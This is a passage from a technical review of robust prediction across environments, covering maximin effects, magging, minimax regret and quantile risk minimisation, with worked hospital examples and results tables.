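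$$2\beta\cdot h - \lVert\beta\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - \lVert\beta - h\rVert^2 \le \lVert h\rVert^2$$

No choice of coefficients can therefore guarantee more than $\lVert h\rVert^2$, and only $\beta = h$ could guarantee that much.

It remains to check that $h$ does so. Moving a small fraction $\nu$ of the way from $h$ towards any $b_e$ stays inside the hull, so it cannot bring us closer to the origin. The squared distance changes by $2\nu\,h\cdot(b_e-h)$ plus a term in $\nu^2$, which is negligible for small $\nu$. Hence $h\cdot(b_e - h)\ge 0$, or $h\cdot b_e \ge \lVert h\rVert^2$, and

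$$V_e(h) = 2h\cdot b_e - \lVert h\rVert^2 \ge \lVert h\rVert^2$$

in every environment. For correlated inputs, the same argument works with squared length measured as $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$. This is the variance of the model's predictions, so the maximin effect is the weighted average of the environments' coefficients whose predictions vary least.

### Three hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each predict an outcome from two uncorrelated measurements with variance one. The coefficients are (2, 1) at A and (2, −1) at B. Every point on the segment between these two points has a first coordinate of 2, so the point nearest the origin is (2, 0). It keeps the effect of the first measurement, which is the same at both hospitals, and sets the effect of the second, which changes sign, to zero.

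Adding hospital C, where the coefficients are (0.2, 0), makes the hull a triangle. C is the triangle's nearest point to the origin, so the maximin effect drops to (0.2, 0). The table gives the explained variance at each hospital for four sets of coefficients. The first row uses the coefficients from pooled training when A supplies 90% of the data and B supplies the rest.

| Coefficients used | A | B | C |
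|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.8), pooled A and B | 4.96 | 1.76 | −3.84 |
| (2, 0), maximin for A and B | 4 | 4 | −3.2 |
| (0.2, 0), maximin for all three | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| (0, 0), no prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Separate models for each hospital would explain 5 at A and B and 0.04 at C. The three-hospital solution gives up about 85% of what the measurements could explain at A and B to explain a very small amount at C. If the first measurement had no effect at C, or a slightly negative one, the hull of the three points would contain the origin and the solution would be (0, 0) for all three hospitals.

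### Is this too cautious?

With enough data to know the coefficients, the maximin model never does worse than no prediction in any training environment. This is because coefficients of zero explain no variance in any environment, so the best achievable minimum cannot be negative. Meinshausen and Bühlmann add that the model's predictions are never negatively correlated with what they leave unexplained. The predictions can therefore understate an effect, but on balance they don't overshoot it. By contrast, the coefficients (2, 0) predict differences between C's patients that are ten times too large.

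The maximin effect is also robust to extreme environments. If a fourth hospital joins A and B, the effect stays at (2, 0) as long as the new hospital's first coefficient is at least 2, whatever its second coefficient is. The same hospital could shift pooled coefficients by any amount.

The coefficients are also fairly easy to interpret. The maximin effect is a weighted average of the environments' coefficients, so an effect with the same sign everywhere keeps that sign. As a rule of thumb, an effect that changes sign is removed, but there are exceptions. If the coefficients are (1, 2) in one environment and (3, −1) in another, the maximin effect is the weighted average nearest zero, about (1.62, 1.08). The second effect survives because removing it would mean relying more on the first measurement, which has a weaker effect in the first environment.

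The same theorem supports the objection that the method is too cautious. A new environment either enlarges the hull or leaves it unchanged, so the answer either moves towards zero or stays where it was. Adding C lowers the explained variance in A and B by 3.24 each, relative to (2, 0), and raises it in C by 3.24. C has this influence even if it treats only one patient in a thousand. As a study adds hospitals, it becomes more likely that one of them has no effect or a reversed one. The method is robust in the sense that bad data cannot inflate its coefficients, but a single hospital that records a measurement with the wrong sign can still erase a real effect for all the others.

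Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard a zero answer as a warning that a standard regression may mislead, since its predictions could point the wrong way in some environment. That warning is useful, but a hospital still needs predictions. They also allow the worst case to be taken over only a chosen share of the possible coefficients, which would let an analyst leave out a hospital like C.

This caution makes most sense when nobody knows which environment comes next and making no prediction is an option, as it is for a currency trader who can stay out of the market. A scientist looking for an effect that holds under all conditions also has good reason to discard one that doesn't. The case is much weaker if the environment is known when the model is used, because A and B could then have their own models. It is also weaker if C's coefficients are small for an incidental reason, such as a faulty instrument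 that adds random error to the measurement.

"No prediction" may also be the wrong baseline for a hospital that already has a model. The hospital could instead require that a new model never do worse than the current one in any environment. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that if the current coefficients lie in the hull, as pooled ones do, the solution is simply to keep the current model. Changing the baseline moves the origin to the current coefficients, so the nearest point of the hull is the origin itself. Other baselines are less restrictive. Subtracting each hospital's lowest achievable risk, for example, gives about (1.38, 0) for the three hospitals.

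In practice, this caution need not reduce average accuracy much. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested this on annual reports by American companies, using word frequencies to predict the volatility of each company's shares over the following year. They trained on 3,000 reports, tested on about 16,000 and used up to 4.3 million word features. On average, the maximin estimates explained about as much variance as the lasso, a standard penalised regression, and the amount varied less between random subsets of 500 reports. The data had no natural environments, so the researchers divided the reports into blocks by date. The result is encouraging for data that drift over time, but the experiment doesn't test a case like hospital C, where one known environment differs sharply from the others.

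### Magging

The nearest-point theorem suggests a simple way to compute the answer: fit a model in each environment separately, then find the right weights. Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Magging*, develop this into a method they call maximin aggregating. If $\hat f_e$ is the model fitted in environment $e$, magging chooses non-negative weights $w_e$ that sum to one and minimise the average squared prediction:

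$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(\sum_e w_e \hat f_e(x_i)\Big)^2$$

Magging chooses the weights that make the averaged predictions small, without looking at the labels again. An effect present in every environment remains, because every weighted average contains it. Effects that differ in sign can cancel, and the minimisation cancels them as far as possible. In the hospital example, magging gives A and B half the weight each, and when C joins, it gives C all of it.

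Bagging and stacking, two older ways of combining models, lack this property. Bagging weights every model equally, and stacking picks the weights that best predict the pooled labels, so strong effects in a small part of the data can sway both. Bühlmann and Meinshausen illustrate the difference with 50 simulated recordings. Each contains the same two-frequency signal, plus noise and seven other frequencies drawn at random from 100. The plain average of the 50 fitted signals looked little like the common signal, while magging recovered it quite well. The simulation suits magging because the common signal is identical in every recording.

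The method is also fast, because computers can fit the models in parallel and the last step is a small quadratic programme with one unknown per environment. Its guaranteed accuracy depends on the worst of the separate fits. Suppose the squared prediction error of each fitted coefficient vector is at most $\eta_1$, each environment's measured covariances are within $\eta_2$ of the shared ones, and the absolute coefficients in each environment sum to at most $\kappa$. Bühlmann and Meinshausen prove that the squared prediction error of the magging estimate is then at most $6\eta_1 + 4\eta_2\kappa^2$. One small hospital with poorly estimated coefficients can therefore make the whole bound loose. Splitting the data can also reduce accuracy. In a simulation by Freni and colleagues with five identical environments, magging had larger errors than a single forest trained on all the data.

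The more serious limit is the assumption that inputs have the same distribution everywhere. When it holds, blending loses nothing. Freni and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Wang, Bühlmann and Guo that the best predictor of any shape is then a weighted average of the environments' own regression functions. When inputs differ, this can fail badly, and Freni and colleagues give an example with one input between −4 and 4. The label follows a line through zero with noise of variance one:

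| Environment | Slope | Share of positive inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 90% |
| 2 | −3 | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% |

Magging can only mix the three lines, so it must use a single slope. Because the slopes include 3 and −3, that slope is zero, and the largest squared error is 49. But the sign of the input predicts the environment well. A predictor with slope 2.4 for positive inputs and −2.4 for negative ones is nearly correct for most cases in all three environments, and its largest squared error is 18.28. It also explains at least 10.24 of the variance in every environment, while magging explains none. A useful common predictor exists even though the origin lies in the convex hull of the three slopes, so a zero from magging is reliable evidence of conflict only if the inputs are similarly distributed across environments.

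On the Californian house prices, where inputs differ between counties, magging's largest error was higher than the ordinary forest's in four of the five held-out sets. In set II, the largest error was 0.950 for magging and 0.525 for the ordinary forest. This version of magging minimised the largest squared error, so the result is evidence against blending separate forests but provides little evidence about explained variance as a goal.

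### New populations without labels

A hospital that wants to use a model trained elsewhere often has its own patients' measurements but not yet their outcomes. *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data* (Guo, 2020) adapts maximin effects to this case. Guo lets the new hospital's measurements have any distribution and assumes only that the relation between measurements and outcome is some mixture of those in the training environments. The hospital can't learn the mixture without outcomes, so the method chooses the model that performs best under the worst possible mixture.

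The solution is again the nearest point of the hull, but the unlabelled records now determine how to measure distance. Let $\Sigma_Q$ be the covariance matrix of the new hospital's inputs, or more exactly the average of $XX^\top$ there, and let $\Gamma_{jk} = b_j^\top\Sigma_Q b_k$. With two training environments, the weight on the first is

$$w_1 = \frac{\Gamma_{22}-\Gamma_{12}}{\Gamma_{11}+\Gamma_{22}-2\Gamma_{12}}$$

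with values below zero raised to zero and values above one lowered to one.

Suppose two environments have coefficients (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the new hospital's two inputs are uncorrelated with variance one, the weights are equal and the answer is (1.5, 1.5). If the first input instead has variance 4, then $\Gamma_{11}=8$, $\Gamma_{22}=17$ and $\Gamma_{12}=10$. The formula gives the first environment a weight of 1.4, which is capped at 1, so the answer is (1, 2). Because the first input now varies more between patients, a large coefficient on it does more harm if that coefficient is wrong. Here (1, 2) guarantees an explained variance of 8, compared with 6.75 for (1.5, 1.5).

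### Confidence intervals for maximin effects

An estimated maximin effect also needs a margin of error, especially when a scientist wants to know whether an effect common to all environments exists. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2016), in *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, proposed the first confidence regions. They derive how errors in the fitted coefficients and covariances affect the estimated maximin effect. In large samples, the resulting error is approximately normal, so the confidence region is an ellipsoid.

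This requires the nearest point to move smoothly when the coefficients change slightly. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore assume that only one set of weights produces that point, and that a slight change in the coefficients would not give weight to an environment that has none. Their method also needs plenty of data. In simulations that met these assumptions, with three inputs and three environments, regions meant to cover the truth 95% of the time did so in 92% of runs with 100 observations per environment and 95% with 500. With 80 inputs and 80 environments, coverage was 38% at 200 observations and 92% at 4,000.

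Guo identifies two common situations in which the normal approximation fails, and the formula for $w_1$ shows why. If the true weight is at or near zero, about half the samples may give a negative value, which is then set to zero. The estimates pile up at zero instead of forming a bell curve. If two environments have nearly the same coefficients, the denominator is close to zero because it is the squared distance between them, and a small error in it can move the weight anywhere between zero and one. Guo found that intervals based on normality covered the true value too rarely in these cases. The bootstrap and subsampling, two standard remedies that recompute the estimate on resampled data, also failed.

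Rothenhäusler and colleagues had found the opposite error when they violated their own conditions. With 20 inputs and at least 100 observations per environment, their regions covered the truth in 99% or 100% of runs. Both findings can be right because the widths are calculated differently. Rothenhäusler and colleagues estimate the variance from the data, and that estimate can become very large when fitted coefficients almost coincide, which widens the region. In one of Guo's illustrations, the normal interval's width is based on the actual spread of the estimates over 500 simulations, so it cannot widen in this way.

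Guo's alternative, called DenseNet sampling, separates the uncertainty about the weights from the uncertainty about the coefficients:

1. Estimate every environment's coefficients and the matrix $\Gamma$, with corrections for the bias that penalised regression introduces.
2. Draw several hundred random variations of $\Gamma$ that are consistent with its estimated error, discard the most extreme, and compute the best weights for each.
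3. For each set of weights, treat the weights as known and build an ordinary confidence interval for the weighted average of the coefficients.
4. Take the union of all these intervals.

With enough draws, at least one is almost certain to be very close to the true $\Gamma$. The weights computed from that draw are then nearly correct, and its interval covers the true effect about as often as intended. Nobody can tell which draw it is, so the method takes the union of all the intervals. The union is wider than any single interval, but Guo proves that its length still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as ordinary intervals do.

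Guo applied the method to the growth of yeast colonies in different media. Some genetic variants had a significant effect in one medium but no significant maximin effect, because the effect was close to zero or reversed in another. The gene KRE33 appeared to have a stable effect across media. Requiring effects to hold in every environment makes maximin effects doubtful for prediction, but it is useful here because the aim is to find genes that matter under all the conditions tested.

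### Extension to classification

The nearest-point formula depends on squared error. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) extends the approach to categorical labels, such as diagnoses. As in Guo's earlier work, the target population has inputs but no labels, and its relation between inputs and labels can be any mixture of those in the training environments. The method minimises the largest cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities.

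Minimising the largest cross-entropy across environments also maximises the smallest improvement over making no prediction, that is, over giving every category the same probability. Equal probabilities have the same cross-entropy in every environment, the logarithm of the number of categories, so subtracting this baseline does not change the solution.

The solution no longer has an explicit formula, which makes its statistical behaviour harder to analyse. Guo and colleagues replace the part of the loss that is common to all environments with a quadratic approximation around the fitted solution, which makes the problem similar to the one for regression again. They show that, if there are $d$ inputs and the smallest environment has $n$ labelled examples, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. This holds only if the environments differ, and the bound gets worse as they become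 more alike. The result also requires far more unlabelled records from the target than labelled ones from the sources.

The two obstacles to ordinary confidence intervals remain. Guo and colleagues simulated two sources with 400 labelled examples each, 20 inputs and 4,000 unlabelled target records. When the sources differed in only a few coefficients, many of the estimated weights were zero, and when the sources were nearly the same, the weights varied widely between zero and one. The estimated effects were not normally distributed in either case. The remedy is again to compute intervals for many slightly altered weights and combine them.

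In another two-source simulation, Guo and colleagues varied the first source's share of the training data from 10% to 90%. Their method had a lower worst-case loss than group DRO and pooled training at every share. They measured the worst case on the target's inputs, which only their method had used in training, so the comparison mainly shows the value of unlabelled data from the place where the model will be used.

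## The case for subtracting the best achievable risk

In the three-hospital example, C limited performance at A and B because even the best model for C barely improves on making no prediction. Another approach is to keep regret, or excess risk, small. Regret is the model's risk in an environment minus the lowest risk that any model of the same class can reach there, even one trained for that environment alone. It therefore counts only the error that a different model could have avoided.

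The idea comes from a dispute over how to act when nobody knows the probabilities. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Abraham Wald studied the minimax rule, which chooses the action whose largest expected loss is smallest. Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951 and objected that the rule is far too pessimistic when applied to total losses. He proposed measuring each loss relative to the best result possible in the same circumstances.

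Suppose a farmer must choose between two crops. In a drought, the first crop loses 100 and the second 99. In a normal year, the first loses nothing and the second 50. Wald's rule selects the second crop because its worst loss is 99 rather than 100. Savage's rule selects the first because it loses at most 1 more than the better crop for the same weather, while the second can lose 50 more.

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, trace their training method to this theory. They note that machine-learning researchers had mostly used regret to evaluate finished models, and rarely as a training objective. As an objective, minimax regret is

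$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\max_e\big(R_e(f)-R_e^*\big),\qquad R_e^*=\min_{g\in\mathcal F}R_e(g)$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the model class and $R_e^*$ is the best achievable risk in environment $e$. The comparison model $g$ can differ between environments, so there may be no single model that reaches all these risks.

### A proof with two distributions

Agarwal and Zhang use a very small example to prove that minimising the largest risk can leave a large regret. The task is to predict a number with a single constant, under squared error. The first distribution always produces 0.1. The second is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. The model class contains only two constants, 0.3 and 0.6. Their risks under the first distribution are

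$$R_1(0.3)=(0.3-0.1)^2=0.04,\qquad R_1(0.6)=(0.6-0.1)^2=0.25$$

and under the coin they are

$$R_2(0.3)=\tfrac12(0.3)^2+\tfrac12(0.7)^2=0.29,\qquad R_2(0.6)=\tfrac12(0.6)^2+\tfrac12(0.4)^2=0.26$$

The best achievable risks are therefore 0.04 and 0.26, and subtracting them gives the regrets:

| Prediction | Risk, fixed | Risk, coin | Largest risk | Regret, fixed | Regret, coin | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
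| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the worst-case raw risk selects a prediction of 0.6, while minimizing the worst-case regret selects 0.3. Compared with 0.3, predicting 0.6 lowers the risk on the coin by 0.03 but raises it on the fixed distribution by 0.21. Almost all the risk on the coin is its variance of 0.25, which no prediction can remove.

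The problem remains even if the model can use any constant $\theta$. The risks are then $(\theta-0.1)^2$ and $(\theta-0.5)^2+0.25$. The larger risk is lowest at $\theta=0.5$, the coin's mean, so the fixed distribution doesn't affect the answer. The larger regret is lowest at $\theta=0.3$, halfway between the two means.

Freni and colleagues state that, for squared error, when the model class contains the true regression function of every environment, minimax regret gives the model that worst-case training would find if the labels had no noise.

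### Guarantees for new data

Agarwal and Zhang also prove a guarantee for models trained on a finite sample. All $n$ training examples come from one distribution, and each possible test distribution reweights it, making no example more than $B$ times as common as in training. The loss lies between 0 and 1. Let $\hat f$ be the model with the smallest worst-case regret on the sample. Then, with high probability,

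$$\max_P \mathrm{Regret}_P(\hat f)\;\le\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\max_P \mathrm{Regret}_P(f)+O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

The fitted model's regret under any of the test distributions is at most the smallest worst-case regret that any model in the class could reach, plus an estimation error. Four times as much data halves the bound on that error, and the bound grows with the complexity of the model class and the number of test distributions. If the distributions conflict, the smallest worst-case regret is large and more data won't reduce it, so the guarantee is most useful when one model can do nearly as well on each distribution as the best model for that distribution.

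The matching guarantee for raw risk is weaker when noise levels differ. In Agarwal and Zhang's example of normal distributions with the same mean but different variances, the regret guarantee limits the risk under each distribution to that distribution's variance plus the estimation error, while the raw-risk guarantee limits it only to the largest variance plus the same error.

Regret can also be easier to estimate than raw risk, because two models' losses on the same noisy example tend to rise and fall together, so their difference varies less from sample to sample. For squared error, if the average of any two models also belongs to the class and some model has negligible regret everywhere, the estimation error for regret shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Under the same assumptions about the loss and the class, the worst-case raw risk can converge at only about $1/\sqrt n$.

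For several training environments, Freni and colleagues prove that the largest regret over all mixtures of them equals the largest regret in any one of them. The argument used earlier for raw risk needs an extra step, since the best achievable risk also changes with the mixture. If the environments have weights $q_e$, then

$$\min_g \sum_e q_e R_e(g)\;\ge\;\sum_e q_e \min_g R_e(g)$$

because one model for the whole mixture cannot do better than a separate best model for each environment. The regret on the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the separate regrets, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

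Their second result covers new environments whose regression function is a weighted average of those seen in training. If the input distribution is the same everywhere and the model class contains all such averages, the bound on regret holds however noisy the new environment is. In the earlier example of a large hospital with a true value of 0 and a small one with an average of 1, minimax regret gives $\theta=0.5$ and a regret of 0.25 at both. At a new hospital with an average of 0.7 and a noise variance of 3, the regret is 0.04, which is within the bound, but the total risk is 3.04.

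Mo and colleagues treat the observed environments as a sample from a larger population. They bound the worst regret over unseen environments that the observed ones can approximate. Their approach makes most sense when there are many environments, as in their application to kidney transplants at hundreds of centres. The bound does not cover environments unlike any of those observed.

When the inputs show which group a case belongs to, we can pursue the more ambitious goal of a small excess risk in every group at once. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) and *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) study this goal for groups such as patients over 70. The goal is feasible because the final predictor need not belong to the original model class, so it can treat different groups differently.

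The guarantee is weaker for rare groups. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* averages each group's excess error over the whole population. If that average is at most 0.01, the excess risk within a group is at most 0.01 divided by the group's share of the population. The limit is therefore 0.02 for a group that makes up half the population, but 0.5 for one that makes up 2%.

### Choosing the baseline

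Minimax regret is one version of the general objective $\min_f\max_e(R_e(f)-r_e)$, in which $r_e$ is a baseline for each environment. Each choice of baseline gives the score a different meaning:

| Baseline | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Zero | Total error |
| Variance of the label | Error relative to no prediction, as in maximin effects |
| Risk of a reference model | Error relative to that model |
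| Best achievable risk | Avoidable error |

Słowik and Bottou argue that baselines may express acceptable differences between groups better than weights on the training data do. A baseline can be compared with a measured error rate, whereas a weight of 0.3 for a hospital has no obvious meaning.

In the three-hospital example, the coefficients are (2, 1) at A, (2, −1) at B and (0.2, 0) at C. Mo and colleagues show that regret in linear regression is the squared distance between the model's coefficients and the environment's own, weighted by the inputs' covariance. Because the inputs here are uncorrelated with variance one, this is the ordinary squared distance, so the model with the smallest worst-case regret lies at the centre of the smallest circle that encloses all three points.

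By symmetry, the centre has the form $(x,0)$. Making it equally far from A and C requires

$$(2-x)^2+1=(x-0.2)^2$$

which gives $x=4.96/3.6$, or about 1.38. The regrets of this model and three others are:

| Coefficients | A | B | C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.8), pooled A and B | 0.04 | 3.24 | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| (2, 0), maximin for A and B | 1 | 1 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| (0.2, 0), maximin for all three | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0 | 4.24 |
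| (1.38, 0), minimax regret | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The regret solution explains 3.61 of the variance at A and B, compared with 0.76 for the maximin effect, but its explained variance at C is −1.35, which is worse than making no prediction. Pooled training would reach the same solution if A and B each made up about 33% of the data and C made up 35%, so C no longer determines the answer alone.

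If all three hospitals had equally noisy labels, using raw risk (a baseline of zero) would also give (1.38, 0). But if C's noise variance exceeded the others' by 4.24 or more, it would give (0.2, 0), the best model for C.

Regret also doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose the first measurement is an earlier reading of the outcome, and an analyst predicts the change since that reading instead of the new level. This subtracts 1 from the first coefficient at every hospital but doesn't change the task. The first coefficient of the regret solution also falls by 1, so its predictions of the new level stay the same. The maximin effect, however, becomes (0, 0), because the three shifted points now surround the origin. Converted back to levels, that is (1, 0), whereas the original analysis gave (0.2, 0).

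However, regret is more sensitive to extreme environments than maximin effects are. Suppose a fourth hospital has coefficients (10, 0), perhaps because it recorded the first measurement in the wrong units. The maximin effect stays at (0.2, 0), but the centre of the smallest circle moves to (5.1, 0). The regret at A rises from 1.39 to 10.61, compared with 5 for making no prediction. Subtracting the best achievable risk stops a noisy hospital from dominating, but a hospital with unusual coefficients still can.

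### Recommendations for practice

Słowik and Bottou turn the regret objective into a procedure for developers who worry that a system will fail some groups of people:

1. Identify the groups at risk in the available data.
2. For each group separately, find the best performance that the chosen kind of model can reach.
3. Decide whether those results are acceptable. If they are not, look for the cause, such as too little data or an unsuitable model, and fix it before going on.
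4. Train one model with the best achievable risks as baselines, so that it performs almost as well in each group as a model built for that group.
5. Deploy the system on a trial basis and examine the cases with the lowest accuracy. If they reveal a group that the developers missed, add it and start again.

No shared model can have a lower risk in a group than the best model of the same class for that group. If speech recognition for one accent has a 40% error rate even when developers optimise for that accent alone, worst-case training of the same kind of model cannot produce an acceptable system for people with that accent and can only make the system worse for everyone else.

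For the fourth step, Słowik and Bottou advise that the shared model may need to be larger than the best model for any single group, because it has to handle all the groups at once.

### Training algorithms

Minimax regret takes more computation than group DRO because it needs the best achievable risk of every environment. The first algorithm, by Agarwal and Zhang, starts by fitting a separate model to each distribution and recording its risk. It then alternates between fitting a model to the weighted data and updating the weights as in group DRO, with regret in place of risk. The final predictor picks at random among the fitted models. To keep the optimisation error below the sampling error, they suggest $n^2$ rounds, which means fitting a million models for 1,000 examples.

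*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* replaces the complete fits with small updates. For $m$ environments, the algorithm trains $m$ separate models alongside the shared one. In each round it

1. draws one example from every environment and takes a gradient step on each separate model;
2. estimates each regret as the shared model's loss on the new example minus the separate model's loss on it;
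3. raises the weights of environments with high estimated regret and takes a gradient step on the shared model's weighted loss.

At first the separate models are poor, so the estimated regrets are too low on average. This bias shrinks as the models improve. For convex losses, the paper proves that the optimisation error falls at close to the best possible rate, roughly $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, and that training can stop at any time.

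The new algorithm was also faster in experiments. On artificial data with six distributions, it reached a worst-case regret of 0.05 in 255 seconds, while the earlier algorithm took 1,471. On census records in six groups, it reached 0.03 in 20 seconds, while the earlier one took 142.

Some models allow more direct methods. Mo and colleagues choose the weights in each round by solving a small quadratic programme. This handles cases where several environments tie for the largest regret, which are common at the solution and slow simpler gradient methods. If the loss never curves more than three times as strongly in one direction as in another, the squared distance to the solution at least halves in every round. For random forests, Freni and colleagues only need to change the constraint $R_e(f)\le t$ in the slack-variable problem to $R_e(f)\le t+R_e^*$.

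Training an extra model per environment takes little compute for 25 counties and a linear regression, but it can take too much for thousands of environments or a large neural network. For such cases, *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* suggests using the risk of a single reference model, shared by all environments, as the baseline, an approach taken from the DoReMi system. It mentions the model with the lowest average risk as one option for the reference.

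If the shared reference minimises the average risk exactly and belongs to the same model class, no other model in that class can have a lower risk in every environment, because its average would then be lower too. The largest difference from the reference is therefore never below zero, and the reference achieves zero, so training can simply return the reference. A shared reference is more useful if it comes from a simpler class and shows roughly how hard each environment is.

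### When raw risk chooses better

Agarwal and Zhang give a counterexample to their own method. Three models have the following risks, where $\epsilon$ is a very small positive number:

| Model | Risk, first | Risk, second | Largest risk | Regret, first | Regret, second | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | $0.5+\epsilon$ | 0.4 | $0.5+\epsilon$ | $0.5+\epsilon$ | 0 | $0.5+\epsilon$ |

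Minimax regret selects model 2, which is better than model 3 by $\epsilon$ under the first distribution and worse by 0.5 under the second. Minimizing worst-case raw risk selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang say is arguably the right choice.

The fault lies partly in taking a maximum, which ignores everything below the largest value. Regret also makes the choice depend on models that are not serious candidates. Model 1 fails completely under the second distribution, yet the regrets of the other two models under the first are measured against its perfect score. If we remove model 1, the best achievable risk under the first distribution becomes 0.5, the regrets of model 3 fall to $\epsilon$ and 0, and minimax regret selects model 3. The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised Savage's rule in 1954 because adding an option that nobody will choose can change the choice among the others. In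 machine learning, a larger model class can have this effect if it adds models that suit one environment and are useless elsewhere.

### Estimating the best risk from little data

The best achievable risk is hardest to estimate in small environments, which are often the ones that worst-case training is supposed to protect. For example, if a hospital has 60 patients, 20 normally distributed inputs and a noise variance of 1, the best achievable risk of a linear model is 1. A regression fitted to those patients has an average squared error of about 0.67 on them, because it partly fits the noise, and about 1.51 on new patients.

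Both figures are poor baselines. If training subtracts 0.67, even the correct model appears to have a regret of 0.33 on the same patients, so training gives the hospital weight just because it is small. At a hospital with 6,000 patients, this false regret would be only 0.003. If training subtracts 1.51, the correct model appears to have a regret of −0.51, and a model with substantial avoidable error could appear good enough.

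To estimate the best achievable risk in a small group, Słowik and Bottou recommend adding examples from other groups at a reduced weight and choosing the weight that gives the best results on validation data from the small group. This still requires enough validation data to measure performance reliably. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* leaves the census records out of one comparison because an unbalanced version of the data, whose smallest group had 364 training records, had too few examples to estimate the best risks accurately.

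### Total error and avoidable error

The more basic objection is that people bear the total error. A misdiagnosed patient gains nothing from learning that no available model would have done better. In the first example of two predictors, A does better on regret, but at the harder hospital it misdiagnoses 8 more patients per hundred than B does. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off patients could reasonably prefer B, despite its higher average error.

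On the Californian house prices, Freni and colleagues measured the largest total error in held-out counties for forests trained with different baselines:

| Held-out set | Ordinary forest | Zero baseline | Best achievable risk | Variance of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 | 2.295 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 | 0.485 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 | 1.683 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 | 1.004 |
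| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 | 1.063 |

The regret forest had a larger error than the ordinary forest in four of the five sets. In set II, whose counties are relatively easy to predict, it had the lowest error of the nine methods compared. The regret forest minimises regret rather than total error, so these results don't show that it failed to do what it was trained to do. They do suggest that anyone who cares about the largest total error should train on that directly, at least when a better model could reduce the error in the hard environments.

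Regret also depends on which inputs and models the developers allow. Suppose hospitals A and B use the model (2, 0), which has a regret of 1 at each because it ignores the second measurement. If the developers delete that measurement from the data, the best achievable risk rises by 1 at both hospitals and the regret falls to zero, even though the predictions don't change. A low regret is therefore good evidence that further training would achieve little with the present data and model class, but it can't show that the system is good enough to use. Słowik and Bottou's third step helps because developers judge each group's best achievable risk as an absolute figure before they subtract it.

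## The case for the average, or for most environments

Maximin effects and minimax regret change the quantity that training compares across environments, but a single environment can still determine the result. Some researchers reject the worst-case objective altogether. Defenders of pooled training argue that, with careful tuning and perhaps with groups balanced in size, it does as well on new data as worst-case methods. Quantile risk minimisation, a compromise between the average and the worst case, seeks low risk in most environments, say 90% of them, and allows the model to do badly in the rest.

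### Low risk in most environments

Eastwood and colleagues proposed quantile risk minimisation because they consider the average too lax a goal and the worst case too cautious. They treat each environment as a random draw from a distribution $\mathcal D$ over all possible environments. For a chosen share $\alpha$, they then look for the model with the lowest limit $t$ that its risk respects in at least that share of environments:

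$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim\mathcal D}\big\{R_e(f)\le t\big\}\ge\alpha$$

This is the slack-variable form of the worst-case problem, except that the risk may exceed the limit $t$ in a share $1-\alpha$ of environments. The smallest possible $t$ for a given model is the $\alpha$-quantile of its risks.

The value of $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. At $\alpha=1$ the objective is the worst case, except that environments with zero probability no longer count. At $\alpha=0.5$ it is the median risk, which leads to the same model as the average risk if the two figures coincide for every predictor. Suppose a developer must choose between three models for ten equally likely hospitals:

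| Model | Risks | Average | Median | 90% quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere | 0.25 at all ten | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Poor at one | 0.10 at nine, 0.60 at one | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Poor at three | 0.02 at seven, 0.30 at three | 0.104 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The model that performs poorly at three hospitals ranks best on both the average and the median. The model that performs poorly at one hospital ranks best on the 90% quantile, and the one that performs the same everywhere ranks best on the maximum.

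The example also shows a weakness. At $\alpha=0.9$ the risk at the tenth hospital doesn't count, so the same model would be chosen even if that risk were 1.00 instead of 0.60. The superquantile, an alternative from finance, averages the risk over the worst $1-\alpha$ of environments, so it accounts for the size of the failure. Eastwood and colleagues use it to connect their approach with DRO.

In practice nobody knows $\mathcal D$, so the quantile must be estimated from the risks in the training environments. Eastwood and colleagues replace each of these risks with a small bell curve and add the curves. The resulting distribution extends beyond the largest training risk, which allows for new environments that are harder than any seen in training.

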